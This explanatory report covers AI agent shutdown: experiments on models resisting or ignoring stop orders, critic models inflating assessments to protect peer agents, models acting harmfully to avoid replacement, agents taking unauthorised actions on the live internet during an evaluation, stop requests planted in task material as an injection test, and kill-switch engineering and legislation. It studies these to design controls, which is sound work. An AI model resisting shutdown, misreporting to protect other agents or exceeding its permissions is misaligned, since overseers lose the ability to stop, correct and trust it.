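Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test, described in *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity*. The team used a stricter measure, counting anything except immediate acceptance of the shutdown as non-compliance, even harmless delays. Without any instruction about shutdowns, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the team warned the model that a shutdown message might come and told it to accept the shutdown, compliance rose to 84%. When the team also made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems and explained how to accept it, the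 model complied every time.

The team then told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, and it still complied in all 1,000 runs. Given the same clear instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs. All three models also complied every time the shutdown request came after they had finished the problems.

These results suggest that the models were trying to finish an assigned task and did not have a general drive to survive. Gemini's written reasoning supports this, though such text may not show why a model acted as it did. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without an instruction about shutdowns, and in 89% of the few non-compliant runs with the warning, the reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

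BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a small replication with o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's wording, compared with 23.4% in the original, and in none of 100 runs with DeepMind's wording. However, the DeepMind team found that Palisade's clarifications worked less well than DeepMind's, so a firm cannot assume that an instruction it considers clear will work.

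Readers of the DeepMind write-up disputed what it proves. One argued that the models had recognised that avoiding shutdown would help with the task, as the theory predicts, and had merely given more weight to explicit instructions. On that view, developers would have to find and forbid each unwanted shortcut, which will not work for long as models improve. One of the researchers replied that a goal given in the instructions is much less dangerous than one a model carries from task to task, because a developer can also instruct the model to give stop orders priority.

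The thread also quotes an Anthropic experiment that is harder to explain as models trying to finish their work. In a fictional company, most models took harmful action to avoid being replaced, even when they had no assigned goal and the replacement had the same priorities. Anthropic could not tell whether the cause was a desire to survive, faulty reasoning or suspicion of the set-up. Both sides could still agree that the payment firm should now state in every agent's standing instructions that stop orders take priority, and test the exact wording.

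### 63,000 stop requests

All these tests used a few invented situations, which a model might recognise from its training data, and none let the model check whether the order was genuine. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, tried to fix both problems in *ShutdownMod* (October 2026).

To test this, researchers take a recording of an agent at work, cut it off at a chosen point, add a request to stop and give the result to a model. This looks to the model like its own unfinished work. It can stop, postpone, refuse or ask the harness to check that the trusted operator signed the request. Postponing, refusing or continuing with the task counts as non-compliance. The harness blocks any further task commands, so the test does no damage.

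Biyani and colleagues tested seven models in three settings. SWE-bench Verified contains bugs from public software projects, Terminal-Bench 2 contains varied command-line tasks, and SWE-chat contains recorded sessions of real developers working with a coding agent. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each setting, six kinds of request and ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models.

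Across all seven models, non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | SWE-bench, signed | Terminal-Bench, signed | SWE-chat, signed | SWE-bench, unsigned | Terminal-Bench, unsigned | Stops on planted requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
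| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 11.0% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 6.7% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 3.7% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The percentages measure how often each model failed to stop. Every model failed at least occasionally, and a low failure rate in one setting did not guarantee a low rate in another. Qwen, for example, ignored fewer than one in 100 signed requests on SWE-bench but more than one in nine on Terminal-Bench.

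Non-compliance also varied with the kind of request. On SWE-chat, it was 2.7% for a plain order to stop and 0.3% for a message that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. The cancellation message had the lowest non-compliance rate in all three settings. This fits the earlier experiments, because a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish. A warning that the agent had nearly used up its computing budget could instead lead it to keep working. Although told to stop immediately, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

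A separate AI model sorted the reasons that agents gave for not stopping, though its labels don't prove what caused the behaviour. In 38.6% of non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, the agent called the request suspicious. Most of these responses came from Qwen, and few used the signature check that could have verified the request. On SWE-chat, the most common reason, at 25.8%, was that the task came first. In another 18.5% of responses, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which looks more like confusion than resistance. On SWE-bench, about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason.

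On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures to obey came after the harness had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine. On the two benchmarks, most non-compliant agents issued the next task command without postponing or refusing. A monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed these agents, so the payment firm should check its action logs for activity after the order.

It is unclear when agents are most likely to obey an order to stop. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end, as more agents described their work as almost finished. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and then fell to 1.9%. On SWE-chat, it hardly changed.

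### What a signature changes

Biyani and colleagues had earlier sent the same six messages as plain text, without a signature or a trusted operator. Non-compliance was usually higher than with signed messages, and 77% of the failures were silent. The differences were largest on Terminal-Bench, where Fable 5 failed to stop 23.0% of the time without signatures and never with them. The unsigned test also used fewer positions and left out other parts of the signature procedure, so the signature may not explain the whole difference.

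An agent can be right to ignore an unsigned message, because anyone might have written it. To test whether agents do so, Biyani and colleagues planted false stop requests in material that the agents read during their tasks. The agents should have ignored these requests, but Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Qwen never did. In these unsigned tests, the models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably also tended to stop most often for planted ones. The pattern is not exact, since GPT-5.6 Sol complied most often with genuine requests but had only the third-highest number of false stops, and 32 cases per model is a small sample.

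If the payment firm's agents ignore real orders, a faulty refund rule keeps paying out, but if they obey false ones, an outsider can halt refunds with a message in a customer complaint. Signed orders could in principle avoid this trade-off. However, the planted requests appeared in the unsigned runs, so they don't measure how much protection a signature check gives. The firm could also have its harness check every signature and attach the result to the order, because many agents that doubted a request did not check it themselves.

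The tests are more realistic than earlier ones but still have some of the same problems. Two other AI models estimated the probability that each recording came from an evaluation. For SWE-chat, their average estimate was 0.43 before the stop request and 0.79 with it, about the same as for a set of real deployments. For the two benchmarks, the average was above 0.9 throughout, so the models under test may have recognised those as evaluations and behaved differently.

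Biyani and colleagues also point out that they tested only how agents responded after a stop request arrived, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would have had a perfect score. The models were pursuing tasks they had just been given, and an agent with a harmful goal left over from training might resist more. All three settings involved software, and when a model chose to stop in its reply, that did not prove the running program would have ended.

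### What 1.4% means for 111 agents

If each of the payment firm's 111 agents independently had a 1.4% chance of ignoring an order to stop, the chance that all of them would stop would be 0.986 to the power of 111, or about 21%. On average, one or two agents would carry on.

All 111 agents would have a 99% chance of stopping only if each ignored no more than about one order in 11,000. Showing with 95% confidence that a model meets this standard would take about 33,000 independent tests with no failures. *ShutdownMod* ran 9,000 for each model. DeepMind's 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3%, at which all 111 agents would stop only 72% of the time.

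The 21% is only an illustration, because it assumes that the agents fail independently. The firm's agents may run on the same model, have similar instructions and receive the same order at the same moment, so they may tend to fail together. In the extreme case, all 111 would stop 98.6% of the time and none would stop the other 1.4% of the time. Shutdowns would then fail less often, but each failure would be far worse, with all 111 agents still running instead of one or two.

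The 1.4% is also an average over seven models and six kinds of request, so the rate for a firm's own models may differ. At Qwen's failure rate on SWE-chat, all 111 agents would stop in only about one of every 1,000 attempts, while four of the models had no failures on SWE-chat. The wording of the order also makes a large difference. At the average failure rate for a plain order to stop, all the agents would stop about 5% of the time, compared with about 72% at the rate for an order that says the task is cancelled. The firm should therefore test its own models with its own orders, and state in those orders that the task is cancelled.

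It can also repeat the order. If an agent's second response were independent of its first, two orders would reduce a failure rate of 1.4% to about 0.02%, and all 111 agents would stop about 98% of the time. An agent that misread the first message might well obey the second, but one that thinks the message is false, or that its task is more important, will probably ignore both, and the person then has to stop it from outside.

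### Asking one AI system to stop another

A person overseeing a chain of AI agents may rely on a supervisor agent to stop a faulty worker agent, or at least to report its failure honestly. Potter and colleagues tested this in 2026 with eight leading models. A model acting as a critic assessed another AI agent or managed the files the agent needed to exist. In most of the six scenarios, doing the job properly would lead to the other agent's shutdown or deletion.

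Some critics gave the other agent better marks than its work deserved or took other unauthorised steps that kept it from being shut down. They did so more often when their records described a good working relationship with it. Potter and colleagues call this peer preservation. "The peer preservation was not mentioned in the prompt at all," Dawn Song, who led the research, said in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026).

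*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* independently repeated part of the study with five of the models. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues had also got different results when they retested Gemini, possibly because Google had changed the model in the meantime.

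The effect may have little to do with loyalty among AI systems. In the replication, models protected a human employee about to lose a job roughly as much as they protected an AI agent. Fortune (2026) reports that Potter and colleagues had suggested a general aversion to harming others and patterns learned from human writing as possible explanations. Even if the motive were kindness rather than solidarity against people, the person in charge would still receive a false report.

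Some models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, sometimes openly refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. A refusal is much less dangerous to the payment firm than a flattering assessment, because the person in charge then knows she has to stop the worker herself.

More capable models may not remove the problem. Within one family of Qwen models, larger versions generally protected their peers less, though not at every step up in size. More reasoning increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In 99% of the misbehaving Kimi K2.5 runs, the chain of thought included an acknowledgement of a conflict with the instructions, followed by a justification for the action. That figure comes from an AI classifier, but it suggests that a monitor reading the reasoning could have caught many of these cases.

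These experiments are better evidence about honest assessment than about obedience to direct orders, because most of the critics were not simply told to shut the other agent down. Honest assessment may matter more to the payment firm. A supervisor that has worked with the same 10 workers for months has the kind of history that made critics more protective. The firm could keep that history out of the assessment and have an ordinary program stop any worker that fails a fixed number of independent tests, whatever its supervisor reports.

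## Does a shutdown order reach every agent and every effect?

Suppose the payment firm's refunds climb to ten times the usual level at 2 a.m., and the person in charge sends all 111 agents an order to stop. Even if their models nearly always comply, one or two agents may carry on. To stop those, she has to act on what they depend on: their harness, logins, network, model and the machine they run on.

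### Six places to stop an agent

| Where the order acts | What it halts | What can keep going | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message to the agent | Agents that read it and comply | Agents that ignore it or have not read it yet | The firm |
| Harness | The agent's loop, so it takes no new actions | Programs the agent has already started, and agents launched elsewhere | Whoever runs the harness |
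| Credentials and tools | Anything that needs a login, such as a refund | Work on local files, and systems that check a login only once | The firm and the owners of the tools |
| Network | Contact with other machines | Work inside the machine | The firm or its cloud provider |
| Model service | Every agent that uses the service, at its next step | Ordinary programs, and agents that can switch to another model | The firm for its own account, the supplier for all customers |
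| Hardware | Everything on the machine | Work on other machines | The owner of the machine |

Sending the shutdown order as a message does the least damage, because a worker can finish a task it has started, such as a refund. But the harness usually adds messages to the model's input only between actions, so a worker that has just begun a two-hour transfer of customer records may not receive the order until the transfer ends.

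Shutting down the harness does not need the model's cooperation, but it can leave other things running. For example, a worker may have written a short program that retries failed refunds every minute. That program contains no AI and does not need the harness, so it will keep sending refunds after the worker has stopped.

The person can stop both by withdrawing the login they use, which also works on agents she does not know about. Salesforce sells a product built on this idea, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. An operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce, as the seller, claims that the order works even if the agent tries to evade it.

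Withdrawing an agent's permission helps only if something checks that permission again afterwards. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that may spend up to $20,000. Its owner lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes a deal above the new limit. The payment firm therefore needs to check permission for every refund. In its August advice, as Turner reports it, the NCSC treats both keys and logged-in sessions as credentials. It suggests using a proxy, a program that passes the agent's requests to an outside system and adds the credential to each one. The agent never holds the credential, so it cannot keep a copy, and closing the proxy cuts off everything that depends on it.

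Cutting the network usually separates an agent from its model, because most firms rent models over the internet. The NCSC ranks network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to no external access with a model hosted on the firm's own machines. The strictest level contains an agent best, but the agent can keep running without an outside connection, so the firm needs another way to stop the model.

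If the firm rents its model, it can cancel its own access. Some harnesses switch to a second supplier when the first is unavailable, which helps during an outage but would also keep the agents running after the firm cancelled. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC also advises organisations to separate the agents, their supporting systems and the model service where possible. The payment firm could then cut its agents off from the model without losing its logs.

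Switching off hardware is a less certain way to stop an agent than it sounds, because powerful AI systems run across many computers and, as Axios points out, there is no single plug to pull. Cloud services often start a replacement when a machine fails, so the firm would have to turn that feature off first. Switching off a machine also wipes its working memory, which investigators may need.

At 2 a.m., the person would do best to start by disabling the refund login, which stops new refunds quickly without affecting the invoice work or the logs. She can then cut the connection to the model, and switch off machines only if something is still running.

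### Agents that outlive their supervisors

If someone shuts down only a supervisor, its workers become orphaned agents, and no one is left to read their reports. Reid and colleagues see this as a sign that an organisation does not keep track of its agents from launch to shutdown. They recommend passing shutdown orders down the chain of agents, limiting how long agents can run and capping their number.

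When shutdowns pass down the chain, the coordinator signals the supervisors as it stops, and each supervisor signals its workers. If the coordinator and the ten supervisors each have a 1% chance of failing to pass the signal on, the order reaches every agent about 90% of the time (0.99 to the power of 11). In the other 10%, at least ten agents keep running.

The 1% may be optimistic if a model decides whether to send the signal. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes a September 2026 study in which Knecht and colleagues tested 17 models. Agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. These controlled experiments do not give a rate for ordinary work, but they are a good reason to have the harness send the signal.

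The harness can also stop all 111 agents directly, without relying on the chain, if it adds each one to a list at launch, including any that workers start. A crashed supervisor then no longer keeps the order from reaching its ten workers. But the list doesn't help with a worker whose machine has lost contact with the harness.

### Letting permission run out

A time limit on access cuts off even a worker that nobody can reach. Suppose each worker's login to the payment system expires after five minutes, and a separate program renews it only while the firm allows the agents to run. When the person orders a shutdown, the renewals stop, and each worker loses access when its current login expires, even if she cannot find the worker.

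In the worst case, all 100 workers are out of reach and have just renewed their logins. The number of actions they can still take is at most:

number of agents × actions per minute × minutes until expiry = 100 × 1 × 5 = 500

If the workers renew at evenly spread times, the average login has two and a half minutes left, and the total across all workers is about 250 minutes. The maximum is 6,000 minutes with one-hour logins and 100 minutes with one-minute logins.

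The other limits that Reid and colleagues recommend restrict the remaining numbers in the calculation. A cap on the number of agents prevents orphans from launching more. Without one, if every agent started another each minute, 100 workers would become 3,200 agents in five minutes. A cap on calls to the payment system stops agents from working faster than one action a minute. The firm also needs a limit on the number and value of refunds, because a worker can run a program that issues 1,000 refunds, which the log may count as one action.

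Shorter limits make the firm more dependent on the renewal program. With five-minute logins, 111 agents need 1,332 renewals an hour, and a fault in the program lasting more than five minutes stops them all. Reid and colleagues note that frequent reissuing works poorly for long-running agents. The firm could use five-minute logins for refunds, where a few hundred extra actions could be expensive, and longer ones for invoice layouts.

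An agent can keep running after its access expires. A worker without a login may keep trying to send refunds, or turn to files that it can change without one. Reid and colleagues therefore also recommend limiting the agent's running time, so that it shuts down even if nobody remembers it exists.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Companies had trouble stopping automated systems long before AI agents. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, lost control of the software that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

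Knight had been installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned this function on, so when customers' orders arrived, the old function started up. It should have stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight had moved the code that counted them and had never retested the function. Another part of Knight's system registered that the orders were complete, but did not pass this on.

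Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders sent to the market in about 45 minutes, and traded more than 397 million shares. Knight ultimately lost over $460 million.

Knight's staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account that held them also collected trades from other sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it, and the monitoring screen did not display the limits. Knight's systems had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

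Knight had no procedure for halting the software or for deciding when to disconnect it from the market. Its technicians looked for the fault while the orders continued. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers as well. Knight would have lost much less if it had disconnected first and looked for the cause afterwards.

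Since 2011, the market access rule has required US brokers to have controls that act before an order reaches the market. These must be reasonably designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an erroneous price or size, or appear to be duplicates. A broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The SEC also faulted Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

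Knight was already subject to this rule when it lost the money, and it had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when another system traded on test data. It fixed that system without checking whether other systems could send faulty orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight in the agency's first case under the rule.

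The payment firm can apply the same principle through its payment provider. If it normally pays 60 refunds an hour, the provider could stop refunds at 120 in any hour. A tenfold surge would reach this limit after 12 minutes, even if everyone at the firm was asleep. Knight's software was only following faulty code, but an AI agent that meets a limit may look for another way to finish its task, so the provider should enforce the limit where the agents cannot change it.

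### Rehearsing the stop

Much of the NCSC's August advice, which formal guidance will eventually replace, is about preparing for such a night. The NCSC wants organisations to give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, block network connections by default and make named people responsible for what agents do. It suggests running agents first during office hours, when more people are watching, and extending their work to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

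The NCSC also wants outsiders to be able to recognise an organisation's agents, for example from identifying information in their messages. This could allow agents to be stopped days earlier. In July, Hugging Face could have asked OpenAI sooner to halt its agents if it had known they belonged to OpenAI.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer access any system. The organisation should test the agents as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what they do together, and should give them no system access until they pass.

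In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes how a network operator might test a stop command. An employee gives an agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a supplier notice and an account update that wait in a queue. Halfway through, the operator withdraws permission. Tsipursky does not accept a green light on a dashboard as proof, so someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all.

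The payment firm could do this with all 111 agents and a test account at its payment provider. It should count refunds in the provider's records, not the agents' reports, and measure the time from the order to the last action. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* illustrates why this matters with a hypothetical case in which a military operator suspends a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them. Under the article's proposed standard, control has failed if people cannot stop the actions in time, whatever the system's goal.

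A drill should also include faults. The firm could crash one supervisor before giving the order, or cut a machine off from the harness, to see whether the time limits stop the orphaned agents. These proposals come from opinion articles that do not report results from real drills. Even after 20 drills without a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as one in seven. A failed drill is more informative because it shows the firm a path it had overlooked.

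### What a stop leaves behind

When the provider's limit takes effect at 2:12, 120 refunds have already gone out. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out that stopping an agent does not necessarily cancel an instruction it has sent to another system. The firm has to find out which payments are pending, which it can still stop and which have reached their recipients. If the agents changed customer records, someone has to correct those separately.

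Reid and colleagues add that once money or data has passed to another organisation, the sender cannot reverse the transfer alone. The sender must rely on the other side's cooperation, a contract or the courts, all of which work far more slowly than agents. The researchers recommend a clearance period in which people can still cancel. If the payment firm held every refund for an hour, it could recover all 120. Its customers would have to wait an hour for their money, so the firm might hold only refunds above a certain sum or beyond the usual hourly number.

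An abrupt stop can also create new problems. For example, a worker may be stopped after sending a refund but before recording it. When the firm restarts the system, another worker sees an unpaid request and pays it again. Firms usually guard against this by giving every refund a unique reference number and having the payment provider reject repeats.

IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* notes that shutting down an AI model could disrupt critical services that use it. Even at the payment firm, suppliers may go unpaid while the agents are off, so the firm needs a way to handle urgent payments without them and staff who still know how to use it.

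### When the alarm may be false

Because the rise in refunds might have an innocent cause, whether to stop first depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose a halt costs the firm $5,000 in lost work, while a real fault loses $2,000 a minute (ten refunds of $200). If the person halts the agents at once, she pays $5,000 either way. If she investigates for half an hour first, a false alarm costs nothing, but a real one costs $60,000 in refunds and then $5,000 for the halt. With p as the probability that the alarm is real:

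stop first if 5,000 < p × 65,000

She should stop first if the chance that the alarm is real is more than about 7.7%, or one in 13. If many other businesses took payments through the same system and a halt cost $500,000, she would need to be about 89% sure the alarm was real, so evidence that justifies stopping one system may not justify stopping another.

Being able to stop only some agents makes this choice easier. In IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises firms to list all their agents and divide them into groups that they can manage separately. The payment firm could then suspend the refund workers with little disruption and let the others continue. If the firm found that the fault had spread, it could stop more groups.

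Software can act faster than a person. In the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives its staff to rule out a false alarm, the payment firm's workers could take another 3,000 actions. Axios reports that OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

An automatic stop works only if its trigger detects the problem. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 specially designed simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitor never caught 20 of the attacks, and it caught only eight in all ten runs. These attacks may have been harder to detect than most faults, but a stop that relied on this monitor would never have triggered for those 20. The refund limit is simpler because it only requires counting.

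### Copies that run elsewhere

The payment firm can cancel its own access to a model, and the supplier can withdraw the model from all its customers, but neither can stop a copy on someone else's computer. Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and suitable machines can run the model without the developer's service, so the developer cannot stop them by closing an account.

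This can be an advantage for the payment firm, because if it runs such a model itself, it can shut the model down without a supplier's help. But other operators control their own copies in the same way, so no one can stop every copy in the world.

Reid and colleagues also consider a more extreme case, in which agents copy themselves, obtain their own computing power and avoid shutdown. A firm might believe it had shut down agents that were still running elsewhere. It could contain this risk by limiting spending and the number of agents, or by using a less capable model. But the risk is close to the limit of what a firm can manage, since even working out which models are capable of such behavior is largely a matter for AI developers and safety researchers.

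People also need to know whose agents they are dealing with before they can ask anyone to stop them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants had to advise the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent.

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a shutdown method that would reach beyond any single firm. AI chips would work only with a valid operating licence. If the issuing authority refused to renew a chip's licence, the chip would stop, and so would any AI system running on it, including a copy of an openly released model.

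Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but CNAS says they would need to be hardened against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. The countries with access to these chips would also have to agree to install the mechanism in all cutting-edge ones. Axios judges that an off switch that AI cannot defeat will not be easy to build.

Even a secure licence would be a poor way for the payment firm to stop its workers in an emergency. If licences lasted 30 days, the 100 workers could take up to 4.3 million more actions before their chips stopped. Shorter licences would stop them sooner, but an error by the issuing authority could then shut down many systems at once. A chip may also run work for several customers, and withdrawing its licence would stop all of that work. The proposal is better suited to limiting who can use large amounts of computing power over months. Nvidia's Sentry,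 launched on 28 September, takes a different approach. According to IT Brew, it is meant to monitor agents at the hardware level and quarantine those that go outside their boundaries.

### Is a local switch enough?

Jason Rebholz, who runs the company Evoke Security, thinks a universal kill switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compares it to shutting down the internet. He told IT Brew that organisations should control their own agents and keep other people's out of their systems. He is probably right about the universal switch, because anyone can download open model weights and run them on chips that need no licence.

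Local switches have stopped agents in practice. In July, the UK AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation. It ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, Eurasia Review reports. Agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, and one had tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The institute says it had intentionally allowed internet access, so this was not an escape from a closed environment, and that it found no evidence of real-world harm.

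The stop was possible because the institute controlled the machines. Outside them, the institute depended on other people, and a maintainer of the software project spotted the code and rejected it. Hugging Face locked OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face's systems a week before OpenAI blocked the evaluation. An organisation can protect itself from agents it cannot switch off if it notices them.

Reid and colleagues warn that when agents from many organisations depend on the same marketplace or model registry, no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through it. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far, but AI agents have no equivalent that works across platforms. Nobody has brought the operators together to build one, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped everyone else's work.

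Without waiting for that, the payment firm can agree with its bank on a contact who is available at night, a time limit on any task the firm's agents hand over, and a period in which payments can be cancelled. These arrangements would cover most of what its own agents can do, but not a copy of the model that someone else runs.

Many organisations seem to lack a usable way to stop their AI systems. Financial Express reports that *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) found no such way in roughly 80% of 1,213 AI incidents. The paper attributes the gap in about four out of five of those cases to missing legal authority rather than missing technology.

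## Who should have the power to order a shutdown?

Lawmakers could authorize the firm that runs the agents, the model's developer or the state to stop an AI system.

### The firm, the developer and the state

The payment firm is closest to the problem. It knows how many refunds are normal at 2 a.m., can disable one login while leaving everything else running, and bears the losses from its own false alarms. But it has no power over agents that other firms run on the same model, and it has less reason to act quickly when others bear the harm.

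The developer can halt a model for every customer, and it may see a pattern across accounts that no single customer could see. But it earns money while the model runs, and its staff can misjudge a warning. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a test did not need to stop. Two weeks later, the same kind of test led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

A government answers to people who neither built nor bought the system, and it can act when a company refuses to, but it usually knows less than the company about what has gone wrong. Officials could also misuse the power, for example to punish a company that had criticised them.

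Each of them may weigh the same alarm differently. Suppose that halting a model for a day costs its developer $1 million in sales and its customers $20 million in lost work, and that a real fault would do $50 million of damage to outsiders, all of which the halt would prevent. A halt is worthwhile if:

probability that the alarm is real > cost of halting ÷ damage prevented

The threshold that counts everyone's losses is 42% (21 ÷ 50). A developer that counts only its own lost sales and expects to pay a tenth of the damage would halt at 20% (1 ÷ 5), which is too soon for its customers. If it expects to pay only a hundredth of the damage, it would never halt. Liability rules therefore affect when a developer uses its switch, even if no official orders it to.

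The US government has already caused a shutdown without a law written for the purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

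### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or H.R. 9917, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown and require the developer to carry it out. The Secretary would act through CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that officials would get no direct access to a company's servers.

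The bill covers a company if it operates a covered AI system or a product that contains one, offers that technology to others, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. An AI system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The payment firm would fall outside the bill because it uses AI but does not sell it.

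Within 90 days of enactment, CISA would have to write rules that require each covered company to be able to:

1. stop the system from running (the bill's term is "inference", the process by which a model produces output);
2. end users' access to it;
3. suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers a risk;
4. shut the system down.

The power to suspend a single account suits a supervision chain best, because the developer could use it to cut off all 111 of the payment firm's agents without affecting any other customer.

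The bill would also require CISA to consider, but not necessarily adopt, a graduated scheme for cases where there is a credible risk of an incident. Possible measures include slowing the system, disabling one capability, suspending the system, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Slowing alone could be useful. At a tenth of their normal speed, the payment firm's workers would take 600 actions an hour, and the person in charge could check a fifth of them instead of a fiftieth.

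An emergency order has a stricter condition. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The term includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. It also includes three kinds of event even if they harm no one: interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment by the system of a "capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control. Loss of control means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

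These definitions would let the Secretary act before people are hurt, but they are very broad. An agent that replaces a refund function with an empty stand-in to make its errors disappear is arguably pursuing a goal that its operator did not intend. Read literally, the bill would require the developer to report this within 15 days of learning of it, and would let the Secretary issue an order. The main limit is that the order must be proportionate to the incident. An "intention" is also hard to prove, because a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show why it acted.

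A company under an order must preserve the model's weights and its operating records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. CISA must then verify this by audit, inspection or similar means, and the Secretary must report to Congress. These checks address the risk that a company mistakenly believes it has stopped everything.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. A company that relied on this route could therefore spend a week under a mistaken order before the official who issued it had to answer. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. The bill gives customers no appeal of their own, so the payment firm would at most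 receive a notice.

Fines run to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaches of the emergency provisions. Before fining a company, CISA must give it notice and an opportunity for a hearing. At the higher rate, a company that only just met the $500 million revenue condition would lose a year of that revenue in 25 days. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $20 million in about three and a half hours.

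### Would the bill have applied to the July attack?

The sponsors cite the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to pass the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover an incident that, like this one, began in an internal evaluation. The sponsors' copy of the text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so they probably wrote the definitions without the attack in mind.

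The bill covers an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that uses adversarial methods to find weaknesses. The government could argue that the agents left the controlled environment when they reached Hugging Face, so the exclusion no longer applied. OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was still "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor limits to controlled environments. The government's reading fits the bill's purpose better, since the exclusion makes sense only for tests that cannot hurt outsiders, but a company facing an emergency order would still have a serious argument against it.

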